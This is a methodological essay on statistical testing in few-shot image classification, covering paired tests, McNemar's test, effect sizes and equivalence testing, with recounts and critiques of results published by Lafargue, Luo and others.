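Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested a new way of adapting CLIP to unlabelled images. They ran it and its rivals on the same 1,000 tasks from each of 11 datasets. For the overall comparison, they used one mean difference per dataset rather than treating the 11,000 tasks as independent. In one setting, the method beat the best rival on 10 of the 11 datasets, with an average lead of 2.3 points. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.020 and the Wilcoxon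 test 0.005. The gains were uneven, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The t-test divides by that spread, whereas the Wilcoxon test counts a very large gain only as the highest rank.

In the other two settings the method led on all 11 datasets, by an average of 9.9 points in one and 2.7 in the other. The Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0010 in both settings because leading on every dataset gives the smallest value that 11 pairs can produce, 2/2,048.

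### Single query images and McNemar's test

When each answer is either right or wrong, McNemar's test compares the two methods image by image. It ignores the images that both methods get right or both get wrong, and counts how many only A gets right and how many only B gets right. If the methods are equally good, the split should look like a series of fair coin tosses, and the exact version of the test calculates the p-value from that.

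Published totals are sometimes enough to show that a paired difference is significant. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report that Qwen3 VL 8B, one of their four language models, classified 95.1% of images correctly when asked only for a label and 83.0% when it also had to justify the label in formal logic. Those percentages fit 274 and 239 correct answers out of 288, or 14 and 49 wrong answers. A paired test compares the images that the model got wrong in only one condition. The most even split possible is 49 to 14, when no image was wrong both times, and even that gives a p-value below 0.0001.

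McNemar's test requires independent answers, so counting several query images from one support set is pseudo-replication here too. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues meant to avoid this by using a single query per support set. But their design has only 104 support sets, and one query image *per class* would give exactly the 288 answers they report. If that is what they used, two to four answers share each support set, and the test's p-values are somewhat too small. The result for Qwen would very likely remain significant after correcting for this, but a borderline result might not.

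Transductive methods raise a similar problem. Mohammad and colleagues apply McNemar's test to individual images in the setting that includes all classes. Their method labels the images in a batch jointly, so one misplaced group can change many answers, but the test treats each answer as separate evidence. The simplest remedy in both cases is to average the answers that depend on each other and run one of the other paired tests on the averages.

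### When the differences carry little information

Lafargue and colleagues warn that accuracies near 100% distort paired confidence intervals. On the bird dataset, they compared fine-tuning with a linear classifier, both built on DINOv2. The one-shot difference is 0.000 ± 0.000, so the two methods had the same score on every task. The other figures for this dataset are consistent with 175 tasks of five query images each.

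An interval of zero width still leaves uncertainty about the true gap. If the methods differed on 1.7% of all possible tasks, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no difference in 175. One answer is worth 20 points in these tasks, so the data can't exclude a true gap of about a third of a point. Other paired procedures don't help here, because resampling the zero differences or flipping their signs only gives more zeros.

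At five shots the result is 0.121 ± 0.247, which is exactly what 33 tasks of 25 query images give when the methods' scores differ by one answer in one task and are equal in all the others. The mean difference then equals its standard error, whatever the number of tasks, so the interval comes from a single query image. Luo and colleagues avoid much of this problem by excluding from FewTrans the datasets on which current networks are nearly perfect.

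Having very few tasks is a separate limit, and it matters most when researchers don't allow images to be reused. With CLIP as the network and five shots, fine-tuning trailed the linear classifier by similar amounts on textures and MSCOCO. The difference is −2.5 ± 3.0 on textures, from what appear to be 16 tasks, and −2.09 ± 0.24 on MSCOCO, from about 2,000. The result is a tie on textures and a clear loss for fine-tuning on MSCOCO.

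When there are few tasks, pairing can slightly widen the confidence interval. The t multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 with eight paired differences and 2.14 with two separate sets of eight scores, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between the two methods' scores exceeds about 0.18. With five tasks or fewer, neither the permutation test nor the Wilcoxon test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05, even if one method scores higher on every task.

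### Why per-task scores have to be published

A reader can't run a paired test from an ordinary results table, because the table gives each method's mean and interval but not the correlation between their scores across tasks. If two methods both have a half-width of 0.52, the half-width of their paired difference could be anything from 0 to 1.04, depending on that correlation.

Bragg and colleagues made it a principle of FLEX that every method runs on the same sampled tasks and that researchers report the result on each task, so that others can run paired tests. The six earlier evaluation suites they compare with FLEX reported only averages, some with standard deviations. Bragg and colleagues considered per-task reporting crucial for a benchmark that keeps the number of tasks low to save computing time. With FLEX's 90 tasks, the gap that a test can reliably detect falls from about 3.3 points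 on separate tasks to about 1.9 on shared ones, if the two methods' scores on the shared tasks have a correlation of 0.675.

Their software computes a checksum of the generated tasks, a short code that lets two teams confirm they have the same tasks. The leaderboard accepts a file of predicted labels, reports intervals and standard deviations, and provides individual predictions on request. Lafargue and colleagues also released their seeds, task descriptions and accuracies, though they list the extra work of saving and publishing this data as a drawback of paired tests.

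A published list of tasks is a stronger guarantee than a fixed seed that both methods get the same tasks. If a program uses one stream of random numbers for both choosing tasks and training, a method that uses more random numbers in training will get different tasks after the first. A list of the image names in each task avoids this, and it also works for teams that use different software.

### Pairing does not repair the reuse of images

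The usual sampler draws tasks that share images, and running both methods on those tasks doesn't make them independent. Let $a(D)$ and $b(D)$ be the two methods' average accuracies over all possible tasks from test set $D$, and let $\sigma_{\Delta,D}^2$ be the variance of the per-task differences within that test set. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\Delta}) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(a(D)-b(D)\bigr) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{\Delta,D}^2]}{T}$$

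Pairing reduces only the second term. The first term comes from the chance that the test set favours one method. A paired interval computed from overlapping tasks leaves this term out, as any closed interval does. Chance effects that help both methods equally cancel whenever the methods use the same test set, even if they don't share tasks.

Pairing can even make a false general claim more likely. Setlur and colleagues found reversals in 15% of their draws of 20 test classes, which implies that the gap between two methods varies across sets of classes with a standard deviation of at least about half a point. Suppose two methods are equally good over all classes, the gap varies by that much, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With 600 tasks on one set of 20 classes, an unpaired test at 0.05 finds a significant difference about 14% of the time, and a paired test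 does so about 28% of the time if the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.675. With 10,000 tasks, the figures are 59% and 76%. The paired test is usually right that the methods differ on those 20 classes, but it is a mistake to extend that result to other classes.

For a paired comparison to cover new images, researchers have to use tasks that have no images in common, as Lafargue and colleagues did. FLEX allows examples to recur across its tasks, so paired tests on its published results apply only to the images already in its datasets. Pairing doesn't change the difference between two methods' means, so the switch to tasks with no shared images must have reversed the ranking of DINO with fine-tuning and CLIP with a nearest-centroid classifier on Traffic Signs.

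## How often does the choice of test change the verdict?

Researchers comparing two few-shot methods choose how to draw the tasks and which rule to apply to the scores. Both choices affect how large a gap must be to count as a difference. Lafargue and colleagues' results on nine datasets show how often these choices change the verdict.

### One comparison under five rules

One example compares logistic regression with fine-tuning on photographs of fungi, in 5-way 5-shot tasks with CLIP as the network for both. All figures in the table are in accuracy points.

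| Rule | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning | Gap | Gap needed | Verdict on logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule, closed intervals | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 68.03 ± 0.95 | 2.83 | 1.83 | better |
| Overlap rule, open intervals | 74.78 ± 1.89 | 71.87 ± 1.96 | 2.91 | 3.85 | tie |
| Half-overlap rule of Cumming and Finch, open intervals | same | same | 2.91 | 2.89 | better |
| Unpaired test, open intervals | same | same | 2.91 | 2.72 | better |
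| Paired test, no image reused | not printed | not printed | 3.22 | 0.79 | better |

Logistic regression leads by about three points in every row, but the gap needed to declare a winner varies almost fivefold. The middle three rows use identical data. The lead exceeds the half-overlap rule's threshold by only 0.02 points, and the unpaired test has a p-value of about 0.04, so a slightly different draw of tasks could easily have changed both verdicts. The paired result is much more secure because the gap is four times the half-width of its interval.

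The last row comes from a separate run with 5 query images per class instead of 15. Smaller tasks allow more of them: the printed differences are consistent with 235 tasks, while the 13,463 test images are enough for at most 134 tasks of the usual size. Most of the gain in precision still comes from pairing. If each method's scores vary about as much as they did in the closed run, with some allowance for the smaller query sets, testing the methods on two separate sets of 235 tasks would give a half-width of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the difference. The reported half-width of 0.79 implies a correlation of roughly 0.86 to 0.90 between the two methods' scores, which is plausible because both start from the same network.

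On the DTD texture dataset with a DINO network, the paired test also gives a tie. The closed intervals are 83.29 ± 0.51 for logistic regression and 81.82 ± 0.51 for fine-tuning. They don't overlap, so logistic regression wins under the overlap rule. The open intervals, 86.10 ± 4.66 and 84.19 ± 5.76, overlap almost completely. The paired difference is 1.75 ± 2.46 points in favour of logistic regression, an interval that includes zero.

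This tie is weak evidence that the methods are equal. Logistic regression leads by 1.5 to 1.9 points in all three versions, and the paired run had only about 16 tasks. If the true lead were 1.75 points, a paired test with that many tasks would detect it only about 30% of the time. Logistic regression may be better on textures in general, as the closed intervals suggest, but 840 images are too few to confirm it.

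With CLIP on the same textures, the paired test's verdict depends on the number of query images. With 15 per class, logistic regression is significantly better than fine-tuning across about seven tasks. With 5 per class, there are about 16 tasks, each noisier, and the result is the tie of 2.5 ± 3.0 points already mentioned.

### The published counts

Lafargue and colleagues combined two networks, CLIP and DINO, with three ways of building a classifier: logistic regression, fine-tuning and nearest class centroid, which works like the classifier in Prototypical Networks. The six combinations form 15 pairs, which makes 135 comparisons across nine datasets. They judged each comparison by the overlap rule with closed intervals, by the same rule with open intervals, and by a paired test on tasks that share no images.

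| Procedure | Comparisons with a winner, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Overlap rule, closed intervals | 114 |
| Overlap rule, open intervals | 57 |
| Paired test, 15 query images per class | 94 |
| Paired test, tuned number of query images | 97 |

Of the 114 comparisons with a winner under closed intervals, 27 became ties under open intervals and had a winner again under the paired test. In another 12, the paired test did not confirm the winner. In one, the other method won under that test.

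These counts can't all describe the same set of comparisons. If the paired test failed to confirm only 12 of 114 winners, it must have found at least 102, but the reported total is 94. The mismatch may arise because the text describes all nine datasets, whereas the chart showing the totals, according to its caption, covers 1, 5 and 10 shots and leaves out Omniglot "for technical reasons". The percentages are therefore only approximate.

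### A recount from the printed results

The study's tables are detailed enough to check 45 of the 135 comparisons. They list closed and open accuracies for logistic regression and fine-tuning, and paired verdicts for every comparison that involves fine-tuning, which gives five comparisons per dataset. The fourth column adds an unpaired test on the open intervals, calculated from the printed half-widths.

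| Dataset | Overlap rule, closed | Overlap rule, open | Unpaired test, open | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| VGG Flower | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| CUB (birds) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Omniglot | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fungi | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Traffic Signs | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| MSCOCO | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Quickdraw | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All 45 comparisons | 33 | 18 | 24 | 37 |

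Switching from closed to open intervals turns 15 of the 33 winners into ties and creates no new winners. The paired test restores 12 of those 15, and the other three are all on DTD, the smallest dataset. It also finds seven winners that neither kind of interval shows, all on the three largest datasets. Switching from closed intervals to the paired test changes 10 of the 45 verdicts (22%) but never reverses which method wins.

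The published rise from 57 winners to 94 combines two changes, because the 57 come from the overlap rule and the 94 from a paired test. In the recount, which separates the two, replacing the overlap rule with an unpaired test on the same open intervals raises the count from 18 to 24, and pairing raises it from 24 to 37. About a third of the increase therefore comes from dropping a rule that was too strict. In an extreme case, Omniglot with CLIP, the open intervals are 91.04 ± 0.89 for logistic regression and 92.83 ± 0.91 for fine-tuning. They overlap by 0.01 points, so the overlap rule gives a tie, although the unpaired p-value is about 0.006.

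With closed intervals, using an unpaired test instead of the overlap rule would change none of the 45 verdicts. The closed intervals are so short that most gaps are either far larger than both thresholds or smaller than both.

### Small gaps change most

Of the 45 comparisons, 27 are between different networks and 18 are between two classifiers on the same network. Differences between networks are often large. On aircraft, CLIP with logistic regression leads DINO with fine-tuning by about 20 points, and it comes out ahead under every rule.

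| Comparisons | Overlap rule, closed | Overlap rule, open | Unpaired test, open | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different networks (27) | 24 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Same network (18) | 9 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

In comparisons between networks, the paired test agrees with the usual closed intervals in most cases. In 18 comparisons between classifiers on one network, the overlap rule with open intervals finds one winner, while the paired test finds 12. Many few-shot papers propose a new way to use an existing network, so their comparisons resemble those between classifiers. An overall percentage such as 23% or 11% depends heavily on the mix of large and small gaps, so it would be different for another selection of methods.

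The choice of test also affects the study's conclusion about fine-tuning, which takes the most compute of the three classifiers. In the 36 comparisons between fine-tuning and another classifier on the same network, fine-tuning loses one and ties 35 under the overlap rule with open intervals. Under the paired test, it loses 14, wins 4 and ties 18. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning isn't worth the extra compute, but the overlap rule would barely support that.

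They add that fine-tuning depends on settings such as the learning rate, and this can matter more than the test. Luo and colleagues' FewTrans benchmark averages the predictions from a range of settings. They found the opposite result on fungi, where fine-tuning CLIP's image network scored 58.9 ± 1.4, against 56.8 ± 1.4 for a linear classifier on its features. The intervals overlap, but an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.04 in favour of fine-tuning. FewTrans tasks also have different numbers of classes and labelled examples, so the settings may not be the only cause. No choice of test could reconcile the two studies, because their gaps have opposite signs.

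FewTrans gives a newer example of intervals overlapping where paired tests find differences. The intervals for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network, overlap on all ten datasets. In separate runs, paired tests found a difference on four of them. The printed p-values and effect sizes are consistent with about 50 tasks per dataset instead of the stated 600, so tests on all 600 would probably have found more differences.

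### When the query count changes

Tuning the number of query images raised the total from 94 winners to 97, which looks like a minor change. The 36 fine-tuning comparisons show more movement than that. With 15 query images per class, the paired test finds 18 winners at 5 shots, and with 5 it finds 19. But five of the 36 verdicts are different:

- **Became ties.** Logistic regression no longer beats fine-tuning on DTD, and fine-tuning no longer beats logistic regression on Quickdraw, both with CLIP.
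- **Gained a winner.** Fine-tuning now loses to both other classifiers on Traffic Signs with CLIP, and to nearest class centroid on aircraft with DINO.

None of the five reverses direction. They are borderline cases in which a new draw of tasks, or slightly more or less noise in each score, is enough to cross the threshold. Some verdicts would also change if researchers repeated the experiment with only the random seed changed. Some of the differences between procedures in the published counts are therefore probably due to chance.

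### The reversal on Traffic Signs

The closed intervals and the paired test give opposite results in one comparison, DINO with fine-tuning against CLIP with nearest class centroid on Traffic Signs. The closed intervals put DINO ahead, the open intervals give a tie, and the paired test puts CLIP ahead.

The study doesn't report the closed accuracy of CLIP with nearest class centroid, but its verdicts allow an estimate. That method's interval overlaps the interval of CLIP with fine-tuning (83.64 ± 0.85) but not that of DINO with fine-tuning (84.20 ± 0.92), so its upper end must lie between 82.79 and 83.28. If its half-width is similar to the others, its accuracy is about 82, roughly two points below DINO with fine-tuning.

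Pairing doesn't change the difference between two means, so it can't have reversed that lead. Lafargue and colleagues note that paired tests never contradict the open intervals. The paired test also used tasks that share no images, so the reversal must have come from how the tasks were drawn.

The four accuracies that the study does print for Traffic Signs change order in the same way, before any pairing.

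| Combination | Images reused | No image reused | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, fine-tuning | 84.20 | 74.93 | 9.27 |
| CLIP, fine-tuning | 83.64 | 76.69 | 6.95 |
| DINO, logistic regression | 83.63 | 75.58 | 8.05 |
| CLIP, logistic regression | 82.99 | 77.02 | 5.97 |

The best and worst combinations swap places. All four accuracies fall, but DINO's fall by about two points more than CLIP's, which is enough to remove a two-point lead.

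Lafargue and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference between the dataset and the wider distribution it comes from. In their reading, DINO with fine-tuning is better on this particular collection of images and worse "across the entire distribution". But both samplers, with and without reuse of images, drew from the same collection. If that collection favoured DINO, tasks drawn from it without reuse should favour DINO too.

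The change in the mix of classes probably lowered all the means on this dataset, and it would explain the reversal better. In an invented example, DINO with fine-tuning scores 70% on tasks made of common signs and 90% on tasks made of rare ones, while CLIP scores 74% and 84%. If half the tasks are of each type, DINO leads by 80% to 79%. If four-fifths of the tasks contain common signs, CLIP leads by 76% to 74%. Both accuracies fall and DINO's falls further, as in the table. Nobody has published the per-class accuracies needed to confirm this pattern.

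Their reading could be partly right on this account. If the number of images of each sign reflects how often drivers meet it, a mean that gives common signs more weight may better reflect performance on the road. DINO would then be better when all signs count equally, and CLIP when common signs count more. Either figure could be reasonable to use, but the reversal would come from the weighting, not from chance in which images were collected.

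Researchers could separate the explanations by giving every class the same number of images and rerunning the sampler without reuse. If DINO with fine-tuning leads on those tasks, the mix of classes caused the reversal. If CLIP still leads, the cause may be the difference in code between the two runs.

### Why a count of winners can't rank the tests

A test that finds more winners isn't necessarily more accurate. Always naming the method with the higher mean would produce a winner in all 135 comparisons, apart from exact ties, but that choice would often be wrong when the gap is small. The true ranking of the methods on new images is unknown for all nine datasets, so the counts show how often the procedures disagree but not which of them is right.

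The case for the paired test rests on the mathematics of correlated scores, not on the number of winners it finds. The higher number is consistent with that case, but a test with too many false positives would also find more winners.

The 12 unconfirmed winners could be closed-interval results that hold only for one set of images, or real differences that the paired test missed because it had too few tasks. The three in the recount are all on DTD, where the paired test had about seven tasks, so a missed difference is at least as likely there as a result that holds only for one set of images.

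The 135 comparisons are also far from independent. They come from six combinations on nine datasets, or 54 mean accuracies under each sampler. Each accuracy is used in five comparisons, so one unlucky draw of tasks can change several verdicts.

To find out which rule is most often right, researchers need comparisons where they already know which method is better. They could treat a very large dataset as the whole population, as Setlur and colleagues did with 120 ImageNet classes, and measure every method on all of it. They could then draw many small test sets, apply each rule to each set, and count how often the result is the better method, the worse one, or a tie.

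## Is a significant difference large enough to matter?

A p-value depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the gap, so it can't show whether the gap is large enough to matter. Suppose two methods are tested on the same tasks and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. This is roughly the value when each method's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.675. A test on 600 tasks would rarely detect a true gap of 0.1 points. With 100,000 tasks, the same gap is about four standard errors from zero and typically gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

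*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compares two simple classifiers on hepatitis data and shows that a small difference can become significant when more measurements are included. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 accuracy differences and 0.048 with all 100, although the estimated gap was under one point. On two other datasets the p-values were both about 0.001, but the accuracy differences ranged over about 35 points on one and 7 on the other.

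### Measures of size

The simplest effect size is the gap in accuracy points, but a point matters more when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40, while going from 97% to 98% removes one in three.

Cohen's *d*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides the gap by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The usual version pools the spread of the two methods' scores:

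$$d = \frac{\bar{A}-\bar{B}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/2}}$$

When both methods run on the same tasks, researchers can divide by the standard deviation of the per-task differences instead. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* gives this paired version, $d_z$, in two equivalent forms:

$$d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{\sigma_\Delta} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $t$ is the paired t-test statistic and $n$ is the number of pairs. As $n$ grows, $t$ tends to grow, while $d_z$ settles near a fixed value.

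If the two methods' scores have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, then the paired effect size is $d_z = d/\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $d$ is the pooled effect size. The two are equal at a correlation of 0.5, and $d_z$ is 2.2 times as large as $d$ at 0.9. When Lafargue and colleagues compared logistic regression with fine-tuning on fungi photographs, the paired gap was 3.22 ± 0.79 points over about 235 tasks, which implies a $d_z$ of about 0.52, a "medium" effect. Dividing the same gap by the likely spread of each method's scores gives a $d$ of 0.23 to 0.28, a "small" effect.

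Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, suggests that an effect size including the correlation best summarizes change within the same individual. By analogy, $d_z$ suits measuring how consistently one method beats another on the same task. The pooled version compares the gap between methods with the variation a user would see between tasks. If a paper reports *d* without its formula, readers can't tell which of these it measured.

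### How often does one method win?

A third measure is the probability that method A beats method B. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by training both methods repeatedly with different data splits and random seeds, then calculating the share of paired runs that A wins.

These measures can differ widely on the same data. In the eight-task example from the discussion of paired tests, method B led method A by an average of 7 points.

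| Measure | Value for the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Gap | 7 points |
| *d* on pooled spread | 0.74 |
| $d_z$ on paired differences | 0.88 |
| Share of shared tasks that B wins | 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Chance that B's score on one random task beats A's score on another | 68% |

Bouthillier and colleagues call method A better than method B only if the result is both significant and "meaningful". It is significant if the 95% interval for the probability that A beats B lies above 0.5, and meaningful if the top of that interval is above a threshold, which they set at 0.75. They compared this rule with common practice in simulations based on five machine-learning problems, from image classification to predicting how protein fragments bind. Every rule used 50 data splits except the one that compared single runs.

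| Rule | False positives | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Require the average gap to exceed a fixed size | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of winning, threshold 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

The rule for "meaningful" is more lenient than it sounds, because the interval for A's win rate only has to reach 0.75. If A wins 32 of 50 runs, the interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.77, so the advantage counts as meaningful. If A wins the same 64% of 600 runs, the interval is 0.60 to 0.68, so the advantage does not count.

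Few-shot researchers would also have to reconsider the threshold, because it came from training runs scored on a whole test set. Those scores vary much less than accuracy on a single few-shot task. If differences are normally distributed, a method needs a $d_z$ of 0.67 to beat another on 75% of shared tasks. With the 8-point spread above, that is a gap of 5.4 points, far larger than most published improvements.

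A method can also win often without being more accurate on average. In the earlier example of many one-point wins and fewer four-point losses, B wins 80% of the tasks but the two averages are identical. Because the formula counts only strict wins, two methods with equal scores on every task would each have a 0% chance of winning, unless researchers count a tie as half a win.

### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

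Luo and colleagues used both a p-value and an effect size to judge whether the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA matters. They report paired t-tests on 600 tasks for each of ten datasets. The first five columns of numbers below are theirs. The last two are recomputed from their values of *d*, assuming 50 tasks per dataset in the first and 600 in the second.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Gap in points | *d* | Printed p | p with 50 tasks | p with 600 tasks |
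|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 63.39 | 63.81 | −0.42 | −0.10 | 0.4859 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 82.21 | 84.45 | −2.24 | −0.55 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | < 0.0001 |
| Fungi | 55.73 | 55.84 | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.8646 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| ILSVRC (ImageNet) | 85.49 | 87.17 | −1.68 | −0.54 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | < 0.0001 |
| Quick Draw | 72.45 | 73.23 | −0.78 | −0.19 | 0.1794 | 0.19 | < 0.0001 |
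| Textures | 68.69 | 69.76 | −1.07 | −0.28 | 0.0562 | 0.053 | < 0.0001 |
| VGG Flower | 96.21 | 97.20 | −0.99 | −0.49 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 | < 0.0001 |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 69.15 | 70.96 | −1.81 | −0.38 | 0.0092 | 0.0099 | < 0.0001 |
| Plant Disease | 83.71 | 82.88 | +0.83 | +0.23 | 0.1102 | 0.11 | < 0.0001 |
| UCF101 (video frames) | 91.07 | 91.31 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.5182 | 0.53 | 0.028 |

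Across all ten datasets, LoRA leads by 0.85 points, with a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁷ and a *d* of −0.22. Luo and colleagues attribute the tiny p-value to the large number of tasks and call the practical difference minimal, because a *d* of about 0.2 counts as small. They also report no significant difference on six of the ten datasets.

The printed p-values don't fit 600 tasks. Since $t = d\sqrt{n}$, a p-value and a paired *d* together determine the number of pairs. On EuroSAT, a p-value of 0.0092 corresponds to a *t* of about 2.71, and $(2.71/0.38)^2$ is 51. The same calculation gives 49 on textures. After allowing for rounding, 50 is the only whole number that fits both datasets, and it also fits the other eight. The overall row matches 500 pairs, which is ten datasets of 50. With 6,000 pairs, a *d* of −0.22 would give a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰.

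If the effect sizes stayed the same with 600 tasks, nine of the ten differences would be significant, all except the one on fungi. The finding of no significant difference on six datasets would then reflect the size of the experiment more than the similarity of the methods.

Some datasets also have sizeable gaps that the overall *d* doesn't show. LoRA's lead of 2.24 points on CIFAR-100 is larger than many published improvements. On flowers the gap is only 0.99 points, but LoRA's error rate is 2.80% against 3.79% for full fine-tuning, which is about a quarter lower. Luo and colleagues explain why full fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" methods like LoRA, yet LoRA leads on nine of the ten datasets here, and the difference on the tenth is not significant.

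Their label for the overall effect is also questionable. The conventional benchmarks are for *d* calculated with the pooled standard deviation, but the printed values behave like $d_z$. In *Equivalence Tests* (2017), Lakens points out that $d_z$ has no agreed benchmarks. He suggests that researchers either reuse 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which assumes a correlation of 0.5, or divide them by $\sqrt{2}$ to get 0.14, 0.35 and 0.57. On the second scale, 0.22 is above the benchmark for "small" and 0.55 is just below the one for "large".

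### Why batch averages inflate *d*

Fifty scores could also come from 600 tasks if the researchers averaged the task results in batches of 12. The p-values would then be right for 600 tasks, but the effect sizes would be about 3.5 times too large.

Averaging $b$ independent tasks into each score divides the standard deviation of the differences by $\sqrt{b}$ but leaves the gap unchanged, so $d_z$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{b}$. The table uses a gap of half a point, a standard deviation of 8 points for the per-task differences, and 10,000 tasks in total.

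| Grouping of 10,000 tasks | Standard deviation of differences | $d_z$ | Chance that the better method wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single tasks | 8.0 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 100 batches of 100 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 73% |
| 20 batches of 500 | 0.36 | 1.40 | 92% |
| 5 batches of 2,000 | 0.18 | 2.80 | 99.7% |

The *t* statistic is about 6.25 in every row because the larger *d* and the smaller number of scores cancel. The effect size *d* goes from negligible to very large, though neither method changes. The probability of winning also depends on the number of tasks behind each score, so neither it nor *d* means much unless the paper gives that number.

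*Explainable AI for phishing URL detection*, which compares classifiers that recognise fraudulent web addresses, reports extreme values of *d*, some in three digits. Its scores are averages over cross-validation folds, and these averages hardly vary. The paper describes the values as artifacts of a near-zero denominator and does not label them as large effects.

The LoRA comparison more likely used 50 single tasks than 50 batches. If it had used batches of 12, the per-task differences on CIFAR-100 would need a standard deviation of about 14 points. Each method's scores on that dataset have a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points in the main FewTrans results, so the two methods' scores would have to be negatively correlated. Luo and colleagues also use 50 tasks in a side experiment on hyperparameters. This evidence isn't conclusive because the paired runs have different accuracies from the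 main results (69% against 88% for fine-tuning on EuroSAT) and may have used another network or other tasks.

### How to establish a tie

Researchers can show that a gap is smaller than some amount they care about, but they can't show that it is exactly zero, however much data they collect. They should fix this amount, called the margin of equivalence, $\delta$, before seeing the results. Mathieu's sequential overlap test also needs a minimum difference of this kind.

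The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which drug regulators use to decide whether a generic drug matches the original. It reverses the usual null hypothesis, so the assumption under test is that the methods differ by at least $\delta$:

1. Test whether the true gap is greater than $-\delta$.
2. Test whether it is less than $+\delta$.
3. Declare the methods equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, and report the larger one.

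Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$ gives the same verdict. The level is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. Since the true gap can't be beyond both margins at once, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at about 5%.

We can test the UCF101 row above for equivalence with a margin of one point. The gap is −0.24 points, and its standard error, calculated from the p-value, is 0.37. The gap is therefore $(-0.24+1)/0.37 \approx 2.06$ standard errors above the lower margin (p = 0.022) and 3.4 standard errors below the upper margin (p < 0.001). Both p-values are below 0.05, so the two methods are equivalent to within one point on this dataset. The 90% interval for the gap runs from −0.86 to +0.38.

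The other five datasets where the paired test found no significant difference all fail this equivalence test, so only one of the six is shown to be a tie at this margin. On aircraft, for example, the 90% interval runs from −1.42 to +0.58, so LoRA could be more than a point better.

### Four outcomes with one margin

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) apply the procedure to networks trained repeatedly with different random seeds. Some of their comparisons use BERT, a language model, after further training on sentence tasks such as RTE and MNLI, which both test whether one sentence follows from another. Another compares two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, on small image networks. Four of the results show the possible outcomes when the margin is one accuracy point.

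| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Gap in points | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two learning rates on RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | different and large |
| Two learning rates on MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | different and trivial |
| Adam and SGD optimisers on images | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | equivalent |
| One or two million pretraining steps on RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | undecided |

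A significance test alone would label the first two rows "different" and the last two "no difference". The gap in the bottom row is ten times as large as the MNLI gap, but its interval includes both zero and nine points.

Some results fit none of the four outcomes neatly. On a sentiment task, the two learning rates differ by 0.84 points, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference is statistically significant, but the interval extends 0.01 past the one-point margin, so the test can't show that the difference is too small to matter. With a two-point margin, the two settings would count as equivalent. Knopov and Shvai recommend printing the interval next to the margin so that readers who prefer a different margin can judge the result themselves.

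### Where the margin comes from

Medical researchers can sometimes ask patients how large a difference they notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where researchers use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because that is the difference at which patients report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal". Few-shot learning has no such standard. Where there is no practical or theoretical basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably detect.

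Knopov and Shvai instead set the margin at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, which they treat as a judgement about the field rather than a statistical choice. In one of their cases, they judged that a gain below 0.01 in the score wouldn't justify the added complexity of a new training method.

The same reasoning applies to full fine-tuning and LoRA. Luo and colleagues report that 600 tasks take 13.3 hours and 12.1 GB of graphics memory with full fine-tuning, and 5.5 hours and 7.1 GB with LoRA. A user willing to lose one point to save this time and memory needs only a one-sided test of whether LoRA is worse by more than that. On the published figures, LoRA passes on eight datasets. On Fungi, the result is too close to the margin to determine from rounded figures, and on plant disease LoRA could be up to 1.7 points worse. The one-point margin is an illustration,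 and a proper test would have fixed it before the results came in.

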